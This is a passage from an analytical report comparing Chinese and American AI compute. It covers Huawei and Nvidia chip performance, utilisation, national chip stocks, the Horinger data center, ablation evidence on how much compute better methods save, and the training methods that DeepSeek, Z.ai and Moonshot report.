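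A four-year lag in the newest chip is less damaging than it sounds because leading developers also train on older chips. According to the think tank IFP, older generations have remained in use for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

### From peak speed to useful work

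The gap between two chips depends on which property matters for the work. The table compares the B300 with the Ascend 950DT, the Ascend 950 variant with the faster memory. Its figures come from Epoch AI, except the B300's eight-bit speed, which follows from the rating of 2.5 H100-equivalents in Cottier and Bye (2026), *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

| Per chip | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
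|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit arithmetic (10^15 FLOP per second) | 2 | 13.5 | 6.8-fold |
| Eight-bit arithmetic (10^15 FLOP per second) | 1 | 4.9 | 5-fold |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 | 2-fold |
| Link to other chips in the same system (terabytes per second) | 1.0 | 0.9 | none |

Chips run faster on shorter numbers, but some speed up more than others, so a change of number format can change the gap between them. If developers learn to train with four bits instead of eight, the B300 becomes 2.7 times as fast and the Ascend 950 twice as fast, while the H100, which has no four-bit mode, gets no faster. A better training method can therefore widen a hardware gap even when it is available to everyone. The gap is narrower with longer numbers. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* equates 16,000 of the older 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 Nvidia Blackwells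 (the generation of the B200 and B300), or about three 910Cs per Blackwell.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the arithmetic units, limits a model most when it writes an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every token. Pretraining processes many tokens at once and does more arithmetic on each byte it reads, so the fivefold or sevenfold gap in arithmetic matters more there than the twofold gap in bandwidth. Reinforcement learning should fall in between, since the model has to write many answers before the developer can reward any of them. If a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 does 3.4 times as much four-bit arithmetic per dollar.

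Huawei is strongest in the links between chips. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Outside the rack, each chip's link speed falls to a ninth. Huawei's planned SuperPoD joins 8,192 chips in one system. By Epoch AI's ratings, the SuperPoD is equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, compared with 180 for a rack of 72 Blackwells.

The link speeds in the table are equal, but they measure different things. Nvidia's figure is a guaranteed speed between any two chips in the rack. Huawei's is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network, where traffic to distant chips passes through several layers of switches and may meet congestion. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much of that speed is left when data crosses the network. The design suits work that a developer can arrange to keep the heaviest traffic between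 neighbouring chips.

Large systems of weak chips also use more power. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* gives about 559 kilowatts for CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's current system of 384 910Cs, and 145 for Nvidia's rack. The Huawei system has about 1.6 times the computing power, so it needs roughly 2.4 times as much electricity for the same peak output. China has plenty of electricity, so compensating for weak chips this way costs less there than it would elsewhere.

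Software determines how much of this hardware a developer can use. Epoch AI cites measurements in which two programs for running models on the same Nvidia rack differed almost fivefold in output per chip. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented. Nvidia's lead in software could shrink as more Chinese developers work on Ascend chips and report faults.

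### Measured utilisation

Published utilisation figures for Nvidia chips vary so widely that low utilisation can cancel the speed gain from a newer generation of hardware. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports 56 per cent utilisation on 128 H100s, or 558 × 10^12 FLOP per second from each chip. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent for pretraining on the newer B300 during steady running, and 18 per cent when the slow periods after restarts are included. At 21 per cent, each B300 delivered about 470 × 10^12 FLOP per second, less than each H100, although its peak on 16-bit numbers is more than twice as high. The two projects trained different models, and Beam's uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it harder to run efficiently.

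*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, because it reports training speeds for one model design, DeepSeek-V3, on successive Nvidia systems. The speed per chip was 368 × 10^12 FLOP per second on the H100, 1,048 × 10^12 on the B200 (in the GB200 system) and 1,233 × 10^12 on the B300 (in the GB300). The B300 was therefore 3.4 times as fast as the H100, although it is rated at only 2.5 H100-equivalents. For models of this kind, counting chips in H100-equivalents probably understates the advantage of owning new hardware.

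Evidence for Huawei's chips is thinner. *TurboGR* (2026) measured utilisation of 25 and 39 per cent on the Ascend 910B, an older chip, when training recommendation models with 84 million and 202 million parameters. A far smaller model reached less than 1 per cent. These results show that Ascend chips can reach ordinary utilisation on some work, but recommendation models are a poor guide to large language models. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100. Its rated performance is 76 per cent of the H100's, so the reported figure is about a fifth lower than the specifications imply.

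Utilisation figures from different projects are also hard to compare because engineers count the arithmetic differently. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which trains models on Huawei systems, counts attention only between each token and those before it, which is about half of all pairs. Counting every pair would give a higher utilisation for the same run. The difference can be substantial, since attention makes up 26.5 per cent of the arithmetic in a small model that *ForgeTrain* (2026) trained on Ascend chips.

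Nvidia's customers can be wrong about their own utilisation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that relies on counters inside the chip instead of the developer's arithmetic. Across 608 production training jobs at Nvidia, it correlated with the usual figures at 0.78 and revealed two errors in how training software counted FLOP. Elsewhere it detected a 2.5-fold loss of efficiency, which is as large as the gap in specified performance between a B200 and an H100.

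If Huawei's chips ran at 25 per cent utilisation and Nvidia's at 40 per cent, the 25-fold gap in output would become a 40-fold gap in useful work. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so this would add only about two months to a follower's lag. The number of chips and their peak speed therefore account for most of the hardware gap, unless the software is so poor that large training runs fail altogether.

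### Can more chips replace better ones?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes his main argument: "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" Huang asks why Chinese companies can't just connect four or ten times as many chips if energy is practically free. He also says China makes at least 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips. Huang has an interest in this conclusion because Nvidia wants permission to sell more to China.

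ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, replies that mainstream chips are mostly the kind found in cars and washing machines. By its calculation, matching 100,000 Blackwells would take more than two billion car microcontrollers. (Epoch AI's lower rating of the Blackwell would halve that, which hardly helps Huang.)

ChinaTalk imagines two countries that each own 2 million H100-equivalents. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, closely connected in a few data centers. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, nearly all of them old or weak. ChinaTalk argues that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models. Huaweiopolis has chips that can't use short number formats and that get data from memory more slowly. It also has to split each task among more chips, so more data travels over the network, which is slower than memory. In a group of eight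 B200s, the memory supplies 64 terabytes per second and the network 14.4.

The thought experiment shows that two clusters with the same total computing power can differ in how useful they are, but it doesn't measure the difference. Huaweiopolis is also an extreme case, with 6.5 million chips that nobody would choose for a frontier training run. ChinaTalk warns that slow communication can even stop a model from learning properly, but in ordinary synchronised training, chips wait for late data before they continue, so a slow network mainly makes training take longer. Liao regards CloudMatrix 384 as a counterexample to ChinaTalk's kind of argument, because it offers more computing power than Nvidia's rack despite its weaker chips.

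Noahpinion's *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* asks why AI companies pay such high prices for Nvidia's chips if cheap, slow ones would do just as well. Those prices are good evidence that better chips make training cheaper or faster, but a developer that can't buy them may still accept the higher cost of training on worse ones.

Huang's argument is weakest on total production. At the average speed of its 2026 chips, Huawei would have to make about 39 million of them to match the computing power of Nvidia's output for the year, but it makes 1.5 million. The argument is much stronger for a single training run, since a developer needs only enough chips for that run.

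### Chips produced and compute available

Foreign chips supply most of the computing power that Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
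| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

About two-thirds of the total is foreign, most of it probably from Nvidia. A companion article by ChinaTalk reached almost the same total by instead estimating how much computing power China's AI industry needs. ChinaTalk later gave the range as 2.5 to 2.8 million. The agreement between the two methods is only limited support for the total, because the demand estimate involves a good deal of guesswork.

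The amount of smuggled compute is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about 1.9 million H100-equivalents if all of them were Blackwells in 72-chip racks, and fewer if some were older chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China since December 2025, but only about 40,000 have arrived.

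ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that these delays matter little for training, which seems right if all the chips for a run are in one data center. A more serious limit is that the rented chips are spread across many sites and owners.

ChinaTalk compares its estimate with a worldwide total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which leaves about six times as much computing power outside China's reach as within it. That is far smaller than the 25-fold gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's yearly output. If training runs differed in the same proportion and effective compute grew twelvefold a year, a sixfold gap would mean a lag of about 9 months, compared with 16 months for a 25-fold gap. Nine months is close to the seven or eight that Epoch AI and CAISI found for models.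 The match may be a coincidence, since the growth rate is an assumption and the stock of chips changes quickly. Nvidia's output in 2026 alone is larger than ChinaTalk's worldwide total.

National totals are also a poor guide to any one developer's computing power. Chinese companies divide their 2.8 million H100-equivalents among many competing laboratories. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

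### The Horinger data center

A single training run needs many chips in one place, so the largest data centers are a better guide to the largest possible runs than national totals are. Cottier and Bye examined Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They identified cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out the power available to the computers. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside.

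An estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs are in operation. Their combined computing power equals that of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much computing power as all these Ascend chips combined.

In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. The increase comes from a building with room for 100,000 Ascend 950s. It adds only 37,000 H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that chips will fill about three-quarters of the space and that each counts for half an H100.

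Horinger is still large enough for a substantial training run. If all its chips worked on one model at 30 per cent utilisation, with 16-bit numbers, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, more than nine times as large, would take about 15 months. So the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 would make the very largest runs impractically slow but still allow runs as large as those used for many leading models.

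The campus may not have been used to train such a model. Satellite images can show that its fans are turning, but not whether its chips are training one model or serving thousands of customers. Chip counts also don't measure how good a developer's methods and data are, or how much it has learned from a rival's models.

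## Controlled training experiments: how much compute better methods save

Researchers measure how much training compute a better method saves by running an ablation experiment. They train one model with the method and an otherwise identical model without it, pick a loss that both reach, and compare how much compute each needed to get there. If the model without the method needed 3 × 10^17 FLOP and the model with it needed 2 × 10^17, the method has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5. On a graph of capability against compute, the method shifts the curve left by that factor.

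Released models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a single change. Ablations can isolate it, but they take several training runs per method, so the public experiments are far smaller than frontier training runs.

### Single changes save little

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers at MIT and Olin College took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its parts with older ones. The model had 3.6 million parameters, and the gains are for training to a loss of 5.3.

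| Part of the model or its training | Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (marks where each token stands) | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Place of normalisation (keeps values in a workable range) | After each layer's calculation to before it | 1.87 |
| Formula for normalisation | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
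| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule (how large the adjustments are at each point in training) | Between three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

Together, these changes save much less compute than their separate gains imply. When the researchers reversed the changes to activation, position encoding, normalisation and schedule all at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. They suspect that an old part does more harm in a modern model than in the model it came from, because it doesn't fit with the newer parts. A follower that had missed all of these changes would waste only about a quarter of its compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that would put it less than a month and a half behind.

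Published gains can also be overstated because researchers tuned the older method badly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, several of which were reputed to be twice as fast. Much of that advantage came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied training recipe, a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. A method whose advantage shrinks as models grow helps a small developer more than a large one, so it slightly narrows a compute gap.

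### The largest gains grow with scale

Other methods save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The study trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM, and fitted a scaling law to each. The reducible loss fell as C^−0.093 for the Transformer and as C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Because these exponents differ, the Transformer has no single compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

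Setting the two reducible losses equal shows that the gain grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The changes made to the Transformer since 2017 barely altered its exponent, raising it from 0.089 to 0.093. Even that small difference, if it is real, would nearly double the combined gain from those changes as compute rises from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP.

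Chinchilla's advice on how to split compute between model size and text is worth little to a small developer and much to a large one. Under the 2020 advice, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73, so most of any extra compute goes into a larger model instead of being shared about equally between model and text. The researchers derive a formula for how much compute the 2020 advice wastes if Chinchilla's loss formula is correct. It gives these values:

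| Training compute under the 2020 advice (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain from switching to Chinchilla's advice |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.07 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

Switching from the 2020 advice would let a developer that used 10^20 FLOP reach the same loss with about 18 per cent less compute, and one that used 10^24 FLOP reach it with 94 per cent less. While both follow the 2020 advice, the larger developer's 10,000-fold compute advantage is worth only about 700-fold, because it wastes a larger share of its compute. Once both switch, it gets the full 10,000-fold advantage. However, nobody trained these models, and the calculation extends the 2020 advice far beyond the runs that produced it.

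The researchers extrapolate that at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, moving from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling contributed a further factor of 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. At 10^16 FLOP, the combined factor could be as low as 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years. Small developers may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from better methods.

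These totals are rough, because the final experiments took only three days on eight old Nvidia chips and the extrapolation goes several orders of magnitude beyond them. The total would be 485 if the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, and about 36,000 if it were a quarter larger.

Firmer evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, for each token. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models. They found that the compute saving over dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, grows with the amount of compute. They predicted a more than sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3 per cent of its experts at a time. To check this, they trained a model of similar design that uses 0.85 billion of its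 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters while using less than a seventh of the compute.

In the fitted formula, the gain from this design grows by a factor of about 1.26 with each tenfold increase in compute. A tenfold compute gap between two developers using this design is therefore equivalent to a 12.6-fold gap between two developers of dense models. The check confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the estimate of how the gain grows comes from runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

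Gains that grow with scale also lengthen a follower's lag. With compute growing fourfold a year and shared methods becoming three times as efficient each year, a tenfold compute gap meant a lag of 11 months. If instead no new methods arrive, and the threefold gain comes entirely from existing methods that save more as training runs get larger, the follower gets that gain only when it acquires the compute. Its lag is then 20 months, the time compute takes to grow tenfold. The real lag should fall between these two figures, and it is longer if more of the measured progress depends on scale.

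### Better data or better algorithms?

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that most of the gain in training efficiency may come from better data. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, which would mean a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web pages with filtered text and with synthetic text (written by models) aimed at the tasks they want a model to do.

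Epoch AI takes much of this case from a blog post by Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Millidge points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. The training-data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI also each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers.

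Millidge admits that this evidence is only suggestive. Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better, so part of its advantage may come from extra compute. Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute better data saves. Epoch AI also has doubts because some studies that try to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still find very fast progress.

Millidge proposed testing the idea by training old and new model designs on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran such a test with seven training recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest dataset gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7. Together, the two changes gave a gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or about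 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so a better recipe helps less when a developer already has good data.

The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and court opinions, did worse than those trained on the much smaller dataset from 2019, probably because few of the questions drew on such material. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers.

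Data filtering may also save less as training runs grow, because larger models have more capacity to spare and can learn something even from poor text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with and without standard filters. The smallest models did better on filtered text, but those with 330 million or more parameters did better on unfiltered text after enough passes over it. Goyal and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal in models that learn from images and text, which they reported in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*.

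Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving the whole archive unfiltered could become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, so filtering still helps at today's frontier. But the best filter becomes looser at much lower compute. In the experiments for *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of text to keep grew with training compute C, as C^0.14 for one collection and C^0.25 for another.

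Strict filtering therefore helps a follower more than a leader, unlike Transformers, which help a leader more. Anyone can also download the filtered datasets that Patel and Han used. But money matters more for the newest kinds of data, such as answers written by experts and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, more than a poorer developer can afford.

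### Does inventing methods take large amounts of compute?

A follower benefits from a method only if it can copy or invent it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original experiments took. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the methods took almost no compute to test, since many of them do the same calculation more efficiently. Some of these still needed many chips at once.

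A limit of eight H100s, or of the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the methods. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow rivals' progress in methods. The compute needed for new methods is rising about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that need almost none. On that trend, a typical method in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and use about 1,000 H100s, which could do the work in a month at 40 per cent utilisation. A large Chinese developer could probably spare that many chips, since China has access to an estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

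But Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later runs that check whether a method still works at scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, is quoted by Epoch AI as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other methods look better at large scale. A comparison at 10^18 FLOP would have put the gain from Chinchilla's advice at only 1.07x, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise, but the same formula gives 18x at 10^24 FLOP. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

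The leader is therefore likely to discover such methods first. But they should become easier for a follower to find as its own training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a world where nobody had invented the Transformer. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss the difference.

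Whitfill and colleagues go further and treat compute as the only input to research on methods. In their model, training efficiency A changes over time as follows:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run the growth rate of A is λ/β times that of E. If growth in compute halves, growth in both training efficiency and the time horizon halves too.

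Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their model, the first AI with a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

The evidence for this link is weak, because compute and time horizons both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, and any other research input that did the same would fit just as well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to separate the effects of compute and labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their analysis implies that researchers can replace compute, and the other implies that they can't. A follower with many good engineers but few chips would invent methods quickly in the first case and slowly in the second.

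If a shortage of chips slows a follower's own research, published methods make up for much of the loss. Barnett's methods all come from papers that any developer can read, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each combine ideas from many organisations. But Barnett's list leaves out any methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, and a follower may have to rediscover them with fewer chips.

### What small experiments miss

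Patel and Han's largest runs used roughly a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute. Experiments of that size don't reproduce many of the problems of frontier training, such as instability or running out of chip memory. Patel and Han think better model designs mattered mainly because they made large runs possible, and this benefit barely shows up in a small ablation. Other methods save time without reducing the number of FLOP, so they have no compute-equivalent gain when researchers count only FLOP. FlashAttention, for example, calculates attention faster and so raises utilisation.

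Reinforcement learning is even harder to study at small scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before a developer can reward it. In the earlier example of 30-token answers, models trained with 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP were right 0.2 and 1.4 per cent of the time. If each model tries every question 64 times, the smaller one gets about 12 per cent of the questions right at least once, and the larger one about 59 per cent. A follower with a tenth of the leader's pretraining compute would then have about a fifth as many questions to learn from.

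Forethought cites research in which small models stop improving from reinforcement learning at a much lower level of performance than large ones. But it knows of no experiment that measures how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Reinforcement learning comes last in training, so its results depend on every earlier choice of data and method. Much of its value probably lies in better performance on tasks unlike those the model practised, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

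Epoch AI cites one study in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, which suggests that the gains from these algorithms also depend on scale. If larger runs generally benefit more, small experiments understate how much a chip shortage hurts reinforcement learning, a training stage that has produced many of the last two years' gains.

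## Training reports from developers short of chips: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot

An ablation measures one method at a time, but a developer short of chips has to make many methods work together in one large training run. Several Chinese developers have published accounts of such runs. The most complete covers DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 US export rules. It calculates as fast as an H100, but its links to other chips in the same machine have less than half the bandwidth.

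V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Each chip therefore did about 343 × 10^12 FLOP of useful work per second. That is 35 per cent of the H800's peak on 16-bit numbers and 17 per cent of its peak on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic. A model of the same design later trained only about 7 per cent faster on H100s with Nvidia's software. Unless the two projects counted their arithmetic very differently, the H800's slow links did not slow DeepSeek's training much.

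The famous figure of $5.6 million for V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours, including later training stages, multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek points out that it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of a cluster. The last stage of training, in which V3 learned to reason from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, accounts for only $10,000, but the total leaves out the R1 model's own training. Osmonbekov reports that US agencies also claim distillation from American models let DeepSeek understate the cost. The figure is a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat the final run using a known method, but a newcomer would also have to pay to develop that method.

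The closest American comparison is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. V3 matched or beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta disclosed that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and about 31 million H100-hours, which is nearly 12 times as much compute and 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 used. Chips did useful work at almost the same rate in both runs, so V3's advantage came from needing less arithmetic.

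If training efficiency triples every year, five months of progress explains only a factor of 1.6. The mixture-of-experts design could explain most of the rest. Tian and colleagues' formula for such models gives a saving of about 12-fold at V3's scale, although they fitted it to runs ten thousand times smaller.

Llama is also a weak baseline, because Meta chose a dense model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, a mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI released in August 2025, which is a quarter fewer chip-hours than V3 took. When American developers also use a mixture-of-experts design, the saving no longer narrows the gap.

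### How V3 saved arithmetic and communication

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. V3's router picks eight experts per layer, and one more expert processes every token. The model can store knowledge in all 671 billion parameters while computing with only 5.5 per cent of them for each token.

The router may favour a few experts, overloading them while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small bias to each expert's score and lowered it after every training step in which that expert was overloaded. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

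The main drawback of this design is communication between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel to them and back. In V3, moving the data took about as long as the calculations, so the chips would have been idle about half the time if they had waited for each transfer.

DeepSeek therefore overlapped calculation with communication between chips. Its schedule, DualPipe, pairs a batch of text going forward through the model with another going backward (the pass that works out how to adjust the parameters). While the chips calculate for one batch, the network carries data for the other. DualPipe also feeds batches in from both ends of the chain of chips that hold successive layers. This shortens the wait at the start and end of each step, but requires the cluster to hold two copies of the parameters.

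DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between machines. Each chip could send 50 gigabytes per second to other machines and 160 within its own machine. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines, transferred it only once to each over the slower network, and used the faster internal links to pass it to individual experts. Even so, 20 of each chip's 132 processing units had to handle communication instead of arithmetic.

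Eight-bit arithmetic is theoretically twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on the same chip and uses less memory. But eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so one very large number can cause smaller numbers that share its scale to round to zero. DeepSeek gave every group of 128 activations (the numbers passing through the model) its own scale, so a very large number affects only its own group. The H800 also rounds too coarsely when it adds up long lists of eight-bit products, with errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 products.

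In trial runs on about a trillion tokens, these measures kept the loss within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit run's. Under the scaling law used by Gundlach and colleagues, a loss 0.25 per cent higher at V3's scale is equivalent to losing about a sixth of the training compute. That loss is modest compared with the gain from arithmetic up to twice as fast.

Few of these methods address limits that the export rules imposed. The rules slowed the links inside a machine, and DeepSeek's clearest response was to avoid tensor parallelism. This common technique splits each matrix among several chips, which then have to exchange partial results in every layer. To do without it, DeepSeek had to save memory elsewhere, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. A developer with H100s would also have had to deal with the slow network between machines, the uneven load on experts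 and the imprecise eight-bit sums.

But some of the design was specific to the chip. *GLM-5* (2026), a model report by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), notes that DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads in V3 to suit the H800 and that this number is wrong for other hardware. Z.ai cut the number of heads in its own model by a third. A developer that copies a method may have to redesign it for its own chips.

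### Cheaper attention

In standard attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The model also has to keep a record of each earlier token in memory, in what is called the key-value cache. Chinese developers have reduced this computation and memory use in several ways.

V3 uses latent attention, which stores one short vector per token and reconstructs that token's full record from it when needed. V3.2 later added sparse attention, in which a small indexer quickly scores all earlier tokens and the model compares the new token only with the highest-scoring ones. Z.ai adopted this method for GLM-5, selecting 2,048 tokens, and found that it cut attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

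Z.ai needed little compute to copy DeepSeek's sparse attention. DeepSeek trained its model on 944 billion tokens to adapt it to the method, while Z.ai's adapted model matched its original after 20 billion. On a smaller model, Z.ai also tested four kinds of attention that use less compute, and all four made the model less accurate at finding details in long texts.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines compression with selection. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and then select up to 1,024 entries. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. All layers also use the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer selects from 250,000 entries and the second uses about 7,800. At that length, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed, and 10 per cent of the cache.

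Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, uses a fixed-size memory in most layers of Kimi K3. For each new token, the layer weakens some of the old information, compares the new information with what the memory already predicts, and stores only the difference. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text. In an experimental model from 2025, this design cut memory use by up to 75 per cent and made output up to six times as fast at a million tokens, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. But a fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text, so K3 keeps full attention in 24 of its 93 layers, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found in the released configuration.

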